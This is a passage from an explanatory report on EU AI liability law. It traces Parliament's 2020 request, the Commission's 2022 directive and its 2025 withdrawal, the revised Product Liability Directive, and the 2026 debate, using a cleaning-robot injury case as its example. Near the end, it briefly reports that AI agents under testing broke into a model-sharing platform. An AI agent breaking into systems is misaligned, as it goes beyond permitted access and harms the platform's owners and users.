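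## From Parliament's 2020 resolution to the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

On 20 October 2020, 25 days after EPRS released Evas's study, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to request an AI liability law. Voss's draft from May already included strict liability for high-risk AI, compulsory insurance, and a presumption of fault for all other AI.

Voss's May draft opens with a list of the documents it is based on, which does not include the study. The same list in the October resolution cites the study by title but gives no figure. The May draft made only the "deployer" liable, meaning whoever decides to use the system, and covered death, injury and property damage. By October, members had added liability for companies that run a system remotely and for some non-physical harm. Evas's legal comparison may have influenced these changes, but her estimate could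 not have, because she did not separately value adding a group of defendants or a type of harm. Parliament also wanted an impact assessment before any further legislative step, so it did not treat the study as sufficient.

### What Parliament asked for

Parliament wanted a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which each country has to write into its own law. The regulation would have covered claims against operators, the parties that control the risk of an AI system and benefit from its operation. In the cleaning-robot case, the operator is the cleaning company. A firm that continuously supplied the robot's data and support could also be an operator, unless the Product Liability Directive already covered it. The family could have claimed the full amount from either company, and the two would then have divided the cost according to how much control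 each had.

An annex would have listed all high-risk systems, and the Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months. The operator of a listed system would have been strictly liable for any harm the system caused, even if the operator had taken care or the system had acted autonomously. The only defence would have been force majeure, such as a natural disaster. Operators would also have needed liability insurance.

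In return, the regulation capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or serious non-physical harm that led to a provable economic loss. The caps applied to the whole accident. If one robot injured ten people and each had a claim worth €400,000, they would have shared €2 million and received €200,000 each.

For AI outside the annex, liability would have depended on fault, but the court would have presumed fault. The cleaning company would have had to prove that it chose a suitable robot, monitored it and installed the updates. National law would still have set the amount of compensation and the time limit for these claims. Parliament described high-risk autonomous systems as "very rare", so even under its regulation, most AI would at first have remained subject to some differences between national laws.

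### The Commission's proposal of 2022

On 28 September 2022, the Commission responded by proposing the *AI Liability Directive*, a narrower and less strict law than Parliament wanted. It would have left national fault-based liability in place and changed only how victims could prove their case. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance for a later review to consider. It also declined to reverse the burden of proof, arguing that higher liability risks might hamper innovation. Evas had also cited innovation, but in support of common liability rules.

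Some of the Commission's evidence supported her premise. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so cited liability, making it the most important external obstacle for that group. The 233 responses to the public consultation showed less agreement on a remedy. Consumer organisations strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses considered it disproportionate. Businesses, especially small ones, were more supportive of easing the burden of proof.

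The directive had two main mechanisms: courts could order companies to disclose evidence, and they could presume a causal link between a company's fault and the AI system's behaviour. Suppose that the family in the cleaning-robot case suspects the company never installed a fix for the vision software, and that the robot counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Their claim would have gone as follows:

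1. The family asks the company for the robot's logs and update records. If it refuses, they go to court with enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as a medical report and witness statements.
2. The court orders the company to disclose the records. According to the European Parliament's summary, the order could cover only necessary and proportionate evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the company disobeys, the court presumes that it breached its duty of care, and the company has to prove otherwise.
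3. The records show that the company left the fix uninstalled for two months. That establishes fault, but the collision could still have had another cause, such as jammed sensors.
4. The family shows that the robot's failure to detect the stroller led to the injury. If the missing fix is reasonably likely to have contributed to that failure, the court presumes that it did. The company can rebut this, for example by proving that the fix only affected detection at night and the collision happened at noon.

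According to *New EU liability rules on AI* (McCormick, 2022), the presumption would have spared victims from explaining in detail how a particular fault caused the damage. It would have applied to all AI systems, whereas disclosure would have been limited to high-risk ones (EU Law Analysis, 2023). For systems that were not high-risk, the court would also have had to find that proving the causal link was excessively difficult for the victim.

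Neither mechanism would have helped a family that could find no fault. If the company had installed every update and its supervisor had been paying attention, the family's claim against it would have failed. Under Parliament's regulation, the company would have had to pay even then, if the annex listed cleaning robots.

| | Parliament's request (2020) | Commission's proposal (2022) |
|---|---|---|
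| Form | Regulation | Directive |
| Who could be liable | Operators | Anyone at fault under national law |
| High-risk AI | Strict liability | Fault-based liability, with disclosure and a presumption of causality |
| Other AI | Operator must disprove fault | Victim must prove fault; presumption of causality in difficult cases |
| Insurance | Compulsory for high-risk AI | Not required |
| Limit on compensation | €2 million or €1 million for high-risk AI | Left to national law |

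Evas's estimate does not apply to the Commission's proposed directive. The projected gain came from replacing different national rules with common ones, but the directive would have kept 27 national laws on fault. It would also have set only a minimum level of protection, which member states could exceed.

The estimate does not fit Parliament's regulation well either. Parliament wanted compulsory insurance, but the R&D-only scenario from 2019, the likely source of the €54.8 billion, includes no additional insurance costs. The assumption of 10% more R&D would also be the same for either law, so the estimate cannot be used to judge which would be worth more. The Commission justified its directive with its own, much smaller estimate.

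### Why the Commission withdrew the directive

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, never began negotiating the directive with each other. They suspended work until they had adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent them a version of the proposal adapted to that act. The Council's working party held only preliminary discussions, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the proposal. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a general lack of interest among governments, partly because the EU was already revising the Product Liability Directive to include software. Poland, however, wanted to continue the work during its Council presidency in the first half of 2025.

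On 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposal for withdrawal. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. This was a prediction, since neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position. Voss, again Parliament's rapporteur, planned to publish his draft report that June, and the plenary vote was due in February 2026.

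Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. A regulation, which Parliament had requested in 2020, would have largely avoided that problem.

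The announcement also followed a summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) concluded that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

Parliament was no longer as united as in 2020. In May 2025 its Internal Market Committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and urged the Legal Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the file, to propose rejecting it. Voss argued in a committee debate that the EU could perhaps combine its 27 liability laws, but said he would consider dropping the directive if it brought no added value to businesses, consumers or member states, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. He and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, later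 asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its next package of digital legislation, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei* reported.

Industry representatives welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, while critics called it a "strategic mistake".

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), on 6 October. On 3 December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the decision in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

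### How supporters used the €498.3 billion figure

Two weeks after the Commission announced the withdrawal, CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) cited the larger estimate to rebut the claim that liability rules stifle innovation. But most of that sum comes from broader effects such as fewer accidents. CEPS mentioned these effects, but they are not evidence about innovation, because a law could prevent many accidents and still reduce research.

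The figure also does not measure what the EU lost by withdrawing the directive. CEPS thought the Commission's proposal was too cautious and wanted a regulation that reversed the burden of proof, extended liability to the developers of AI models, and imposed strict liability for systems that the AI Act prohibits. CEPS's other economic argument, that differing national rules and court procedures burden small companies most, does not depend on the estimate.

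Opponents mostly argued that the directive was unnecessary. The law firm Reed Smith, in its commentary *The EU legislative machine pulls back*, took the view that ordinary civil law and the revised Product Liability Directive should be enough. This affects whether Evas's €498.3 billion figure still applies, though not how she calculated it. Her baseline assumed no common EU action, but by 2025 the EU had adopted the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, so some of the benefits she expected might come from those laws instead.

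### The 2025 case for strict liability

Parliament published Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission approved the withdrawal. The Legal Affairs Committee had requested the study. Bertolini, who directs a European research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, concluded that neither the withdrawn directive nor the revised Product Liability Directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

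Because a single operator would be responsible for each high-risk system, the family in the robot case would know whom to sue without finding out what caused the collision. The operator would compensate them and could then try to recover the money from the software supplier or whoever else was at fault. That second dispute might be just as technical, but the companies involved would have access to the logs and contracts. Under the Commission's directive, the family would have had to deal with most of the technical questions themselves, with some help from the court.

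The main difficulty is deciding who counts as the operator. A hospital may use a diagnostic system sold by one company and built on a model that another company trained and still updates. Making the hospital liable is convenient for the patient, but the hospital may have little control over the risk and little power to negotiate compensation from a large developer.

Bertolini also used the AI Act's definition of high risk, which includes AI in areas such as education. Parliament's 2020 definition focused on autonomous systems that could harm people at random, such as passers-by. Strict liability is an established way to handle physical accidents, but it is harder to apply when a university rejects a student's application, because the parties may disagree about whether any harm occurred.

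### The law in December 2026

Member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the EU corrected the second date, which was 9 December in the original text. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so the new directive would not cover an accident caused years later by a cleaning robot sold in November 2026.

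Many member states were late in writing the directive into national law. In September 2026, the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) counted three that had finished and twelve that had drafts. The delay matters to victims because a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until national law implements it.

For a new robot, the directive removes several obstacles the family faced under the 1985 version. Software now counts as a product, so the family can claim against the firm that wrote the vision software. They can also claim for the stroller, whatever its value, and for the father's psychological harm if it is medically recognised, because the new directive covers both kinds of damage, as Inside Privacy notes. The manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update if the software was still under its control. The directive also includes disclosure rules and presumptions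 that make a defect easier to prove, so claims against manufacturers now have some of the provisions the Commission proposed in 2022 for fault-based claims.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the family still has no claim against the cleaning company for failing to install a fix or supervise the robot. The directive leaves claims based on contract or fault to national law. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that, with the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, no EU rules harmonise fault-based liability for AI.

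Financial losses are another gap. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it merely loses a customer's money. The article gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A customer in that position has to rely on the contract or on national law.

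The revised directive also offers little to a company harmed by an AI system still under development, because it covers products that companies have put on the market or into service and compensates individuals rather than businesses. Accidents during testing have made this limitation more important. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, called for a liability law that covers testing and development.

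Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted the Commission to bring back liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, argued that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Benifei had answered this argument a few days earlier in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), saying that fines under the AI Act can punish a company but do not compensate its victims. Voss, from Kokalari's political group, called for an international AI inspection system with liability requirements. The Commission defended the withdrawal and pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. As of late October, it had not proposed a replacement.
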